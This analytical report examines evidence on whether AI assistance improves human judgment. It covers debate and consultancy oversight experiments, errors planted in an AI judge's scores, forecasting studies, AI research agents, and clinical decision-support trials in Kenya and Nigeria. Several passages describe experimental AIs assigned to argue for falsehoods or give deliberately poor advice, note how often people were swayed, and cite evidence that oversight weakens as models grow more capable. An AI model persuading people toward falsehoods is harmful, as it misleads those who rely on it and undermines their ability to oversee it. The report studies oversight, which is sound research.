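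The improvement after debate in the newer study is statistically significant, but the comparison with consultancy is less clear. The percentages correspond to 53 correct answers out of 92 after debate and 39 out of 80 after consultancy. A simple 95% interval for the difference runs from 6 points in favour of consultancy to 24 in favour of debate. The debate group also started 10 points lower, and the scores of people who are guessing tend to move back towards 50% when they are asked again, so debate may not explain all of that group's improvement.

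Consultancy is also an easy method to beat, because few people would use an assistant that was wrong half the time. Comparing debate with an AI that gives its best answer is a harder test. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a modern frontier model in which an oversight method had beaten that baseline.

Researchers can't replace the human judges with language models to save money, because the results depend on the judge. In the study by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had the two AIs work through their disagreement together instead of arguing. This method beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest AI judges but did slightly worse for stronger ones.

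### Planting mistakes in the advice

Researchers can also insert mistakes into an AI's advice and count how many of the mistakes people catch. This can work even on open-ended tasks, because researchers only need to know that the planted advice is wrong, not what the best answer is.

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, planted errors in an AI judge's scores for 12 teaching videos. They changed 34 of the 120 scores by at least two points, but eight of these changes later proved unsuitable, which left 26 planted errors. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored each video from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each score, and could revise their own. The researchers warned them that the AI could be wrong but did not tell them about the changes.

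The experts disagreed with the planted scores 44% of the time and with correct AI scores 10% of the time. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. They also caught excessive praise more often (51%) than excessive criticism (40%).

The experts revised only 21% of their own ratings where the AI's score was a planted error, and 17% where it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad AI score without changing their own. But someone who rejects the AI's score has no reason to change a rating they made without it. Revisions are harmful when they move towards the planted score and away from the reference. The paper reports that 17% of the revised ratings did this, or about 11 of 312 ratings in all.

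Noticing an error without acting on it is a bigger problem when the rater is supposed to mark the work down. *VibeVideoBench* (2026) planted defects in videos and asked an AI judge to score them. The judge's reports mentioned every video that had been mirrored or reordered, but most of the checks that should have failed because of these defects still passed. A study should therefore record both whether raters notice an error and what they do about it.

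Dong and colleagues also used the 86 scores they had left unchanged to test whether the AI helped. After the experts saw the AI's scores, their average distance from the reference score fell by 0.14 points (interval 0.10 to 0.19), from 0.87 to 0.73. But the reference scores came from a single adjudicator who had read the AI's comments, so the AI may have influenced them as well as the experts' scores.

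To check this, the researchers built other references using only the ratings experts gave before seeing the AI's scores. The gain shrank to between 0.05 and 0.10 points, depending on how they combined the ratings. Like the consensus in the sleep study, these references are biased towards unaided work, which makes the remaining gain more convincing. But no group scored the videos twice without AI, so some or all of that gain could have come from seeing the videos a second time.

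The experts also agreed more with each other after they saw the AI's scores (Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.38 to 0.50). Dong and colleagues count this as independent evidence that the AI helps experts judge more consistently. The increased agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because the experts had all seen the same scores.

### Questions that settle later

People make forecasts before the answer exists, so the AI can't have memorised it. Once the outcome is known, no expert panel has to decide who was right.

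In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues asked people in November 2023 to forecast six figures for the end of that year, such as the number of commercial flights and the dollar's value in roubles. They randomly gave each person one of three assistants. Two used GPT-4 Turbo, one with instructions to follow the habits of excellent forecasters and the other with instructions to be overconfident and ignore how often similar things had happened before. The third used a weaker model with instructions not to forecast. The table shows the average error of the 991 people in the analysis, on a scale that makes the six questions comparable.

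| Assistant | All six questions | Without the Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Good forecasting advice | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Deliberately poor advice | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Both GPT-4 Turbo assistants reduced errors, by 24% and 28%. The assistant designed to give poor advice did at least as well as the other until the researchers removed a question about the computing power of the Bitcoin network. With only six questions, one question can change which assistant looks better, no matter how many people take part.

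People didn't simply copy the assistants' forecasts. When the researchers asked the poor assistant directly for the number of flights, its forecast was 46% too high, yet people who used it made much smaller errors on that question than the control group. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the study doesn't show what caused the improvement. Discussing the question with a capable model may have been enough. The control group also had an AI, so the study doesn't measure how much either assistant would help someone who had none.

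A newer study, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026), compared 12 three-person teams without AI with 14 that could use one of four language models. It measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). With 26 teams, the study could clearly show only a large effect of AI. The teams with AI also developed their own ways of using it, so the study can describe which ways were associated with accurate forecasts but can't show that they caused the accuracy.

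Researchers could add forecasts to a task that has no correct answer. For example, doctors who write treatment plans could also predict whether each patient will come back within two weeks. This would show whether the AI improves their predictions, but not whether another plan would have been better.

### Research questions that only the authors have answered

An unpublished paper can serve as something close to a hidden answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to a conference but not yet made public. Each agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 to spend on the model, plus computing power for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions, and scored one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both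 clear rejections.

The study tests AI alone, so it can't show whether the agents would help a researcher. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. A blinded comparison of people working on the same question with and without AI would test whether the AI helps.

The study is still useful here because it separates work that is easy to check from work that isn't. The agents fixed faulty computers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. But they gave up good ideas after small, weak tests, and answered criticism by adding caveats instead of rethinking the research. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the research questions had many of the same problems. An earlier agent from the same team, with a similar set-up, had built and released an iPhone app, so success at building software was a poor guide to research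 ability. This is early evidence because the study covered only two research questions, and newer models may do better.

Experts also found it hard to predict which abilities would carry over. Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues surveyed 12 of their co-authors. Nine of the 11 who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, but this didn't happen.

### Does the result carry over?

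The effect of assistance depends on how often the AI is right and how well people resist it when it is wrong. In the COVID-19 study, 51% of people who were right changed their answer when the single AI argued for a falsehood, compared with 75% of people who were wrong when it argued for the truth.

Suppose doctors react in the same way, are right in 60 of 100 cases without help, and make mistakes unrelated to the AI's. If the AI is right 80% of the time, it is right in 0.8 × 40 = 32 of the cases the doctors get wrong, and they change their answer in 75% of these, or 24. The AI is wrong in 0.2 × 60 = 12 of the cases the doctors get right, and they give up a correct answer in about six of these.

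| How often the AI is right | Mistakes corrected | Correct answers lost | Net effect per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 24 | 6 | +18 |
| 60% | 18 | 12 | +6 |
| 40% | 12 | 18 | −6 |

A test on questions with known answers might produce the results in the first row, while harder questions with no answer key might produce those in the last. The doctors behave the same way in both cases, but nobody would see the harm in the second. The results would be even worse if the AI's mistakes were more convincing on hard questions.

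Tasks with known answers may well be easier for the AI. Researchers need questions that experts can settle, which favours narrow ones. The model may also have seen published questions and answers in training, and Kirgis and colleagues used unpublished papers partly to avoid this. People may also be better at checking answers on such tasks, because they can look up a fact but not the best treatment plan.

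Planted errors may likewise be easier to spot than natural ones. Dong and colleagues kept only planted errors that viewers could check from the video itself, without outside knowledge. But one biology video wrongly described DNA as being copied during cell division instead of before it, and all 12 experts accepted the explanation until the AI pointed out the mistake. If the AI had made that mistake in its own advice, they would probably have missed it too. Dong and colleagues didn't measure how often experts caught the AI's natural errors, and they left the six largest out of their analysis of error detection.

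Researchers can use planted errors to estimate how many natural ones people miss, but the estimate depends on whether both kinds are equally easy to spot. Suppose reviewers catch half of the planted errors and also find ten natural ones. If they are equally likely to catch either kind, there were about 20 natural errors and they missed about ten. If they are half as likely to catch a natural error, there were about 40 and they missed about 30.

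Researchers could measure the difference by collecting real mistakes that the AI has made, having experts confirm them, and mixing them with planted ones. They could also test whether results carry over between different kinds of questions with known answers, for example by estimating the benefit in law and medicine, using that to predict the benefit in engineering, and checking the prediction. Several correct predictions, including some for harder questions, would support the argument that results also carry over to tasks with no answer key. The argument would be stronger if people checked the AI's claims and rejected bad advice at similar rates on both kinds of task.

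The evidence of this kind is mostly weak or discouraging. Carro and colleagues had some people judge a debate and then answer a different question about the same topic. These people answered the second question correctly 58.4% of the time, and the interval, from 49% to 67%, includes the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers suggest that the benefit of the debate carries over, because accuracy was almost the same as on the debated question. But the interval for the difference between the two accuracies runs from −15 to 13 points, so the benefit could also have disappeared.

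The success Bowman and colleagues reported did not carry over to the less familiar questions Recchia and colleagues chose. Stronger models may also be harder to supervise. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study of four oversight games, including debate, in which supervisors succeeded less often as the AI became more capable.

A failure on cases with known answers is easier to generalize than a success. The experts in the video study missed more than half of the planted errors, even though they could have checked every one by rewatching the video. They are unlikely to do better when the errors are subtler and there is nothing to check them against.

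## Do expert ratings and real outcomes agree when a study measures both?

Researchers can also check expert ratings against what happens to the people a decision affects. Two studies in Kenya collected both expert ratings and patient outcomes for the same AI assistant. A third study, in Nigeria, compared different doctors' ratings with each other and with laboratory tests. In all three, experts who read the records thought the assistant had improved care, but the evidence from patients and from doctors who had examined them is much less clear.

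### The first Kenyan study

Penda Health runs a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. Penda's assistant, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the medical record while the clinician fills it in. A green light means it has found no problem, a yellow light offers advice, and a red light opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge but doesn't have to follow.

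In early 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. Korom and colleagues compared 20,589 visits to clinicians who had the tool with 18,990 visits to clinicians who didn't. (The paper's abstract gives a slightly higher total of 39,849.) They also asked 108 physicians to read the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. The physicians, who did not know that the study involved an AI, rated four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and a 1 or 2 counted as an error. The table leaves out the first month, which clinicians were given to get used to the tool.

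| Part of the visit | Fewer errors with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% | 22% to 41% |
| Tests | 10% | 1% to 19% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% |

The physicians often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, with a kappa between 0.22 and 0.29. This makes a real effect harder to detect but doesn't create a false one. However, a false effect could appear if the physicians shared a preference for fuller notes, because clinicians with AI wrote longer ones. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with AI and 490 without it. Someone who reads only the record also can't tell whether a clinician forgot to ask a question or asked it and didn't write down the answer. This may be partly why history-taking improved the most. OpenAI also paid for the study, selected the physicians and took part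 in the analysis.

Penda called patients eight days after their visit. Of those who answered, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. This difference could be due to chance. About 60% of the visits had no outcome data, so Korom and colleagues treat the result as exploratory.

The ratings and the telephone calls don't contradict each other. The published figures imply that the physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without AI, yet only about 4% of patients were still unwell a week later. Most of the errors evidently made no difference that patients noticed by then. Even in the most favourable case, where treatment errors were the reason every one of those patients was still unwell, removing 13% of the errors would cut the share of unwell patients only from 4.3% to about 3.7%. A study with this many answered calls would detect a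 change that small less than half the time.

Patients' behavior after a visit can also be a misleading measure of care. When the physicians thought a clinician had prescribed an inappropriate medicine, 7.9% of patients later sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% when they judged all the medicines appropriate. Korom and colleagues, who ran this analysis after the study, suggest that patients were reacting to whether they got the medicine they felt they needed. If an assistant reduces needless antibiotic prescriptions, more patients could therefore seek care elsewhere.

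### A trial designed around patients' outcomes

Agweyu and colleagues ran a randomised trial in the same network between April and July 2025, with 103 clinicians and 9,691 patients. Research assistants phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days, and lost touch with only about 1% of them.

The main endpoint was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that a patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or hospital care, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Someone has to judge whether a diagnosis was missed or a prescription was inappropriate, so even this endpoint is partly an expert rating.

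A panel of six Kenyan family physicians decided which cases counted as failures and rated the notes from 2,000 visits. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 favours the assistant in the first three rows, and one below 1 favours it in the last row.

| What the researchers measured | Odds ratio with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |
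| Comprehensive notes | 1.68 | 1.24 to 2.27 |
| Treatment failure | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |

The ratings clearly favour the assistant. The result for treatment failure is in the same direction, but it is compatible with anything from a large benefit to a slight harm.

The panel did not know which notes came from clinicians with AI, according to the University of Birmingham's press release *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The paper describes this blinding only for treatment failure. Even with blinding, clinicians could copy the assistant's suggestions into their notes, so the notes could improve more than the care.

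The researchers checked some decisions one by one and found no clear improvement in how clinicians used antibiotics and malaria drugs or handled high blood pressure and child malnutrition. For example, 42% of feverish patients in the AI group received the right antibiotic treatment (which could mean none), compared with 46% in the other group. This comparison included only 315 patients, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit, but it doesn't add support to the panel's view that treatment plans were better.

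### How did adjustment reverse the result?

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with AI and 2.0% without it, but the adjusted odds of failure were lower with AI, so reports of the trial differed. The University of Birmingham's press release gives only the raw percentages, while NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports a 23% decrease in failures that was not statistically significant.

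Both can be true, as an invented example with two clinics shows. Clinic A treats sicker patients than Clinic B, and more of its patients happen to see clinicians with AI.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90 failures in 3,000 patients (3.0%) | 40 in 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 6 in 1,000 (0.6%) | 24 in 3,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 96 in 4,000 (2.4%) | 64 in 4,000 (1.6%) |

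The AI cuts failures by a quarter in each clinic, but it looks harmful in the totals because three-quarters of the assisted patients attended the clinic where failure is common. Comparing patients within each clinic avoids this kind of reversal, known as Simpson's paradox.

The real clinics were similarly unbalanced. At Zimmerman, the largest, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with AI and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but this imbalance is the most likely reason. Their analysis also allows for differences between clinicians, so one clinician with many failures has less influence on the result.

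The adjusted figure is the better estimate, because the researchers compared like with like and had planned the analysis that way. It still depends on a statistical model, and people may reasonably be less confident in a result that changes direction when the model is applied. The paper reports that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the assistant. This is weaker evidence than 14 independent results would be, because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

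A future trial could reduce the problem by allocating clinicians separately within each clinic, as Penda did in the first study. Some imbalance would remain because some clinicians see more patients than others.

### How many patients would be enough?

Agweyu and colleagues planned their trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference, the usual approximation is:

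patients per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the failure rate without AI and p₂ is the failure rate with it. The researchers multiplied their sample size by 1.5 because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. The table applies the same multiplier to several possible benefits.

| Event | Rate without AI | Rate with AI | Patients needed in total |
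|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 2% | 1% | 7,000 |
| Treatment failure | 2% | 1.5% | 32,000 |
| Treatment failure | 2% | 1.75% | 139,000 |
| Hospital stay or death | 0.36% | 0.27% | 183,000 |

The trial's target of 9,000 was large enough for the first row, with some allowance for patients who dropped out, but far too small for the other rows.

Trial co-author Bilal Mateen told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference in treatment failures. By this formula, that is about the size needed to detect a one-eighth reduction in treatment failures. The paper's figure of more than 100,000 is for rarer events, such as hospital stays and deaths. In the trial, 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group died or went to hospital, a difference small enough that chance could have reversed it.

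A benefit too small for the trial to detect could still be worthwhile. The best estimate is five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 fewer to one more. Running the model cost 4 cents per patient. If the best estimate is right, this comes to about $8 per failure avoided, not counting staff time or the cost of building and maintaining the software.

### Asking doctors who have met the patient

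The Kenyan panel had to judge care from notes. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, also asked doctors who had examined the same patients. Their study took place in two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, and is a working paper that has not been through peer review. Each visit had five steps:

1. A community health worker with a three-year diploma questioned and examined the patient, then wrote a plan.
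2. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker could revise it.
3. A physician saw the patient separately and provided the actual treatment.
4. Researchers offered tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, if the physician had not already ordered them.
5. The physician read the test results, then rated the health worker's original and revised plans without being told which was which.

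Nobody treated patients according to the health workers' plans. This protected patients from bad advice, but it also means the study can't show whether the AI made anyone healthier. It shows whether the revised plans agreed with the judgments of better-informed doctors and with laboratory results.

The 21 health workers saw 660 patients. After reading the AI's comments, they changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients, the diagnosis for 41% and the tests for 33%. They said the AI had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits, and reported an error by the AI in only 0.5%. But in a survey at the end, 10 of 18 health workers said the AI sometimes made errors. They had to write an explanation whenever they reported an error during a visit, which may have discouraged them from reporting errors.

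The physicians saw far less improvement. The table covers the 450 patients in the main analysis of their ratings.

| Problem according to the physician | Original plans | Change after AI advice, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Any error in treatment | 64.2% | −0.9 |
| Missing diagnosis | 42.6% | 0.0 |
| Missing medicine | 38.3% | −2.5 |
| Wrong or unnecessary medicine | 20.8% | +0.4 |
| Missing care instructions | 41.1% | −2.2 |
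| Could cause short-term harm | 52.4% | −1.8 |
| Could cause long-term harm | 8.6% | −0.9 |

Only the reductions in missing medicines and missing care instructions were statistically significant. The health workers also ordered slightly more tests that the physicians considered useless, about 10 per 100 patients instead of 8.

For the share of plans with any error, the interval runs from about 4 points lower to 2 points higher. That rules out a large improvement, whereas the Kenyan trial could not rule out a large reduction in treatment failure. But counting plans with any error is a crude measure, because a plan with three errors still counts as wrong after the AI has fixed two.

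The researchers therefore also asked the physicians how much healthy time the patient would lose under each plan, and gave them a scale with familiar mistakes as reference points. On that scale, a child loses about five hours of healthy life on average from an unnecessary antibiotic, 11 weeks from untreated malaria, and 28 years from not getting the right antibiotic for septic shock. The average loss fell by 147 hours after the AI's advice, but the interval runs from a decrease of roughly 840 hours to an increase of 545. The average is very imprecise because a few life-threatening mistakes outweigh hundreds of small ones.

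### What did the laboratory tests show?

A laboratory result doesn't depend on how well anyone writes. The table compares the tests the health workers wanted to order with the results patients eventually received. Patients with none of the relevant symptoms count as negative.

| Condition | Positive patients | Of these, health worker ordered the test: before AI | After AI | Negative patients with a test ordered: before AI | After AI |
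|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 15 | 13 | 12 | 300 | 278 |
| Urinary infection | 15 | 2 | 3 | 25 | 38 |
| Anaemia | 49 | 4 | 5 | 37 | 60 |

Across the three conditions, the health workers would have detected 19 of 79 positive cases before the AI's advice and 20 after it. They cut back on malaria tests, which is sensible in the dry season, when malaria is uncommon. But they added tests for the other two conditions, and nearly all of those were negative. In the missed malaria case, the AI had advised the health worker to make sure the test was positive before starting treatment, but the health worker deleted the test and kept the drug.

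The additional negative tests may still be worthwhile, because a urine test costs about 50 cents and finding one more infection could justify a dozen negative results. Giving the right treatment also matters more than ordering a test. The share of cases with the wrong treatment for one of these conditions was 7.4% before the AI's advice and fell by only 0.4 percentage points afterwards, which could be due to chance.

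The table also shows a weakness in using the physicians as a reference standard. They ordered the right test in only 16 of the 79 positive cases, and in four of the 49 cases of anaemia. They were more selective than the health workers, ordering far fewer tests that came back negative. But a health worker who took the AI's advice and tested for anaemia that the physician had missed would score worse when compared with the physician's plan.

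### Why did two groups of doctors disagree?

Abaluck and colleagues also gave the records of 59 patients to academic physicians at a university and teaching hospital in Kano. Two of them independently reviewed each patient's records, which included both versions of the health worker's plan, the treating physician's notes and the test results. Like the treating physicians, they were not told which version was assisted.

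| Rating of the same 59 patients' plans | Academic reviewers | Treating physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Original plans with any error | 63.4% | 93.2% |
| Change in plans with any error | −15.8 points | −3.6 points |
| Change in plans that could cause short-term harm | −12.5 points | −5.0 points |
| Change in plans that could cause long-term harm | −8.4 points | −6.5 points |
| Assisted plan less harmful, minus unassisted plan less harmful | +25.4 points | −7.1 points |

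All the academic reviewers' changes were statistically significant and none of the treating physicians' were, but that alone doesn't show that the groups disagreed about the AI. For plans with any error, the two effects differ by about 12 points. If the two estimates were independent, the interval for that difference would run from −1 to 25 points, so the difference could just barely be due to chance. The evidence of disagreement is stronger on which plan was less harmful, where the difference is about 32 points and the interval runs from 6 to 59.

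The comparison is also limited because the researchers chose patients whose treating physician had rated the original plan as very harmful or had seen a big difference between the two versions, so the 15.8-point reduction is not an estimate for ordinary patients. The treating physicians also found errors in nearly all the original plans, so the AI had to fix more problems before a plan counted as free of error. The paper gives two accounts of whether its calculation allowed for two reviewers rating the same patient. If it did not, the academic reviewers' results are less certain than they appear.

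When Abaluck and colleagues read the cases, much of the disagreement seemed to come from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The AI often told health workers to address it, even though its instructions described high blood pressure as a low priority unless there were signs of serious heart disease. The academic reviewers saw more benefit in this advice than the treating physicians did.

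### Could the rating procedure explain the result?

At first, a software error meant that the treating physicians always saw the unassisted plan before the assisted one, and this lasted nearly four weeks. Once the order was random, they judged the second plan less harmful more often than the first, by 7 percentage points, so the error would have made the AI look better than it was. When the researchers discovered it, they publicly registered a decision to exclude the affected ratings, which reduced the sample for this analysis from 660 patients to 491. The physicians' ratings were complete for 450 of those 491.

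The treating physicians could sometimes tell which plan was assisted. They guessed right for 50% of patients and wrong for 36%, and were unsure about the rest, which gives a blinding index of 0.14. They also gave better ratings to the plan they believed was assisted. Either they favored AI or they assumed the better plan was the assisted one. Since they guessed right more often than wrong, favoring AI would have raised the ratings of the assisted plans, so it can't explain why they saw so little improvement.

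Abaluck and colleagues also had GPT-5 rate the plans. It rated 96% of the original plans as potentially harmful in the short term, compared with the physicians' 52%. Its ratings also showed almost no improvement, with a reduction of 1.1 points. This is weak confirmation, because GPT-5 rated nearly every plan as potentially harmful, which left little room to record a modest improvement.

In the first Kenyan study, by contrast, AI judges found a larger benefit than physicians did. Physicians found 13% fewer treatment errors with the assistant, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 found 22% and 19% fewer. Korom and colleagues suggest this could be because AI Consult is itself a language model that assesses notes, so clinicians whose notes it rates well may also get good ratings from a similar model.

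### Which explanations fit the evidence?

One possibility is that reviewers who read only the record reward good notes. This fits the Kenyan studies, where the assistant prompted clinicians to write more and the clearest gains were in what they wrote. It explains less in Nigeria, where the academic reviewers could also read the treating physician's notes, and GPT-5, which had only text, gave less favorable ratings than they did. The treating physicians, however, had information that the others lacked. For example, a physician who has talked to a patient may doubt that the patient will take blood pressure tablets every day.

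The academic reviewers may instead have been right. They had four years of postgraduate training and may have known more about the long-term risks of high blood pressure, which can cause a stroke years later. If so, an outcome measured after 14 days would miss much of the assistant's benefit. But this can't explain much of the Kenyan result, because the assistant there did not lead to more treatment for high blood pressure. Clinicians newly diagnosed it in 4.7% of the adults they saw with AI and 5.5% of those they saw without it. They started treatment in 17% of the newly diagnosed cases with AI and 24% without it, though both differences could be due to chance.

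The strongest explanation for the Kenyan trial's results is that bad outcomes were rare and most patients would have recovered anyway. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, makes this point in the University of Birmingham press release.

The few patients who benefit may benefit a great deal. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. AI Consult flagged his fast heart rate, she listened to his chest and heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri believes she would otherwise have sent him home. One story can't show how often this happens, and a missed heart defect might not cause trouble within 14 days.

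Some features of the Kenyan trial may also have hidden a benefit. Clinicians in the two groups worked in the same buildings and could exchange ideas. The trial began four days after the first study ended, in the same network, so some of its unassisted clinicians had probably used AI Consult shortly before. Korom and colleagues had found that clinicians with the assistant learned to avoid its red warnings. The share of visits that started with a red warning fell from 45% to 35% during their study. If clinicians kept these habits without the assistant, the two groups would have been more alike than the researchers intended.

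Rare outcomes can't explain the Nigerian result, because the treating physicians found many errors that the AI could have fixed. But the AI's advice was mixed. Abaluck and colleagues used GPT-5 to compare the AI's suggestions with the treating physician's plan. The AI suggested an average of 3.8 changes per patient. Of these, 53% would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have taken it further away, and the rest had an unclear effect.

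The health workers barely distinguished good suggestions from bad, following 37% of those that agreed with the physician and 34% of those that didn't. This comparison can understate the quality of the AI's suggestions, since one that differs from the physician's plan may still be reasonable. But if the physicians' plans were usually better, following suggestions almost at random would produce the many changes and little improvement seen in the ratings.

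Part of the problem is that the health workers may have recorded too little for the AI to give good advice. To test this, the researchers replaced the health worker's description of each patient with the physician's and asked the AI for new comments. Its suggestions about tests improved, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that conflicted with the physician's plan.

In Kenya, by contrast, clinicians seem to have often failed to act on good advice. The panel considered 92% of the red warnings it reviewed safe and appropriate, but judged clinicians' responses to 72% of them unjustified. Persuading clinicians to act on the advice may therefore have mattered more than improving it. In the first month of the earlier study, before Penda began coaching clinicians and showing them how they compared with their colleagues, treatment errors were only 4% lower with AI, a difference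 that could have been due to chance. The 13% reduction came afterwards. The same coaching might do harm in clinics like those in Kano, because health workers there would also follow more of the bad advice.
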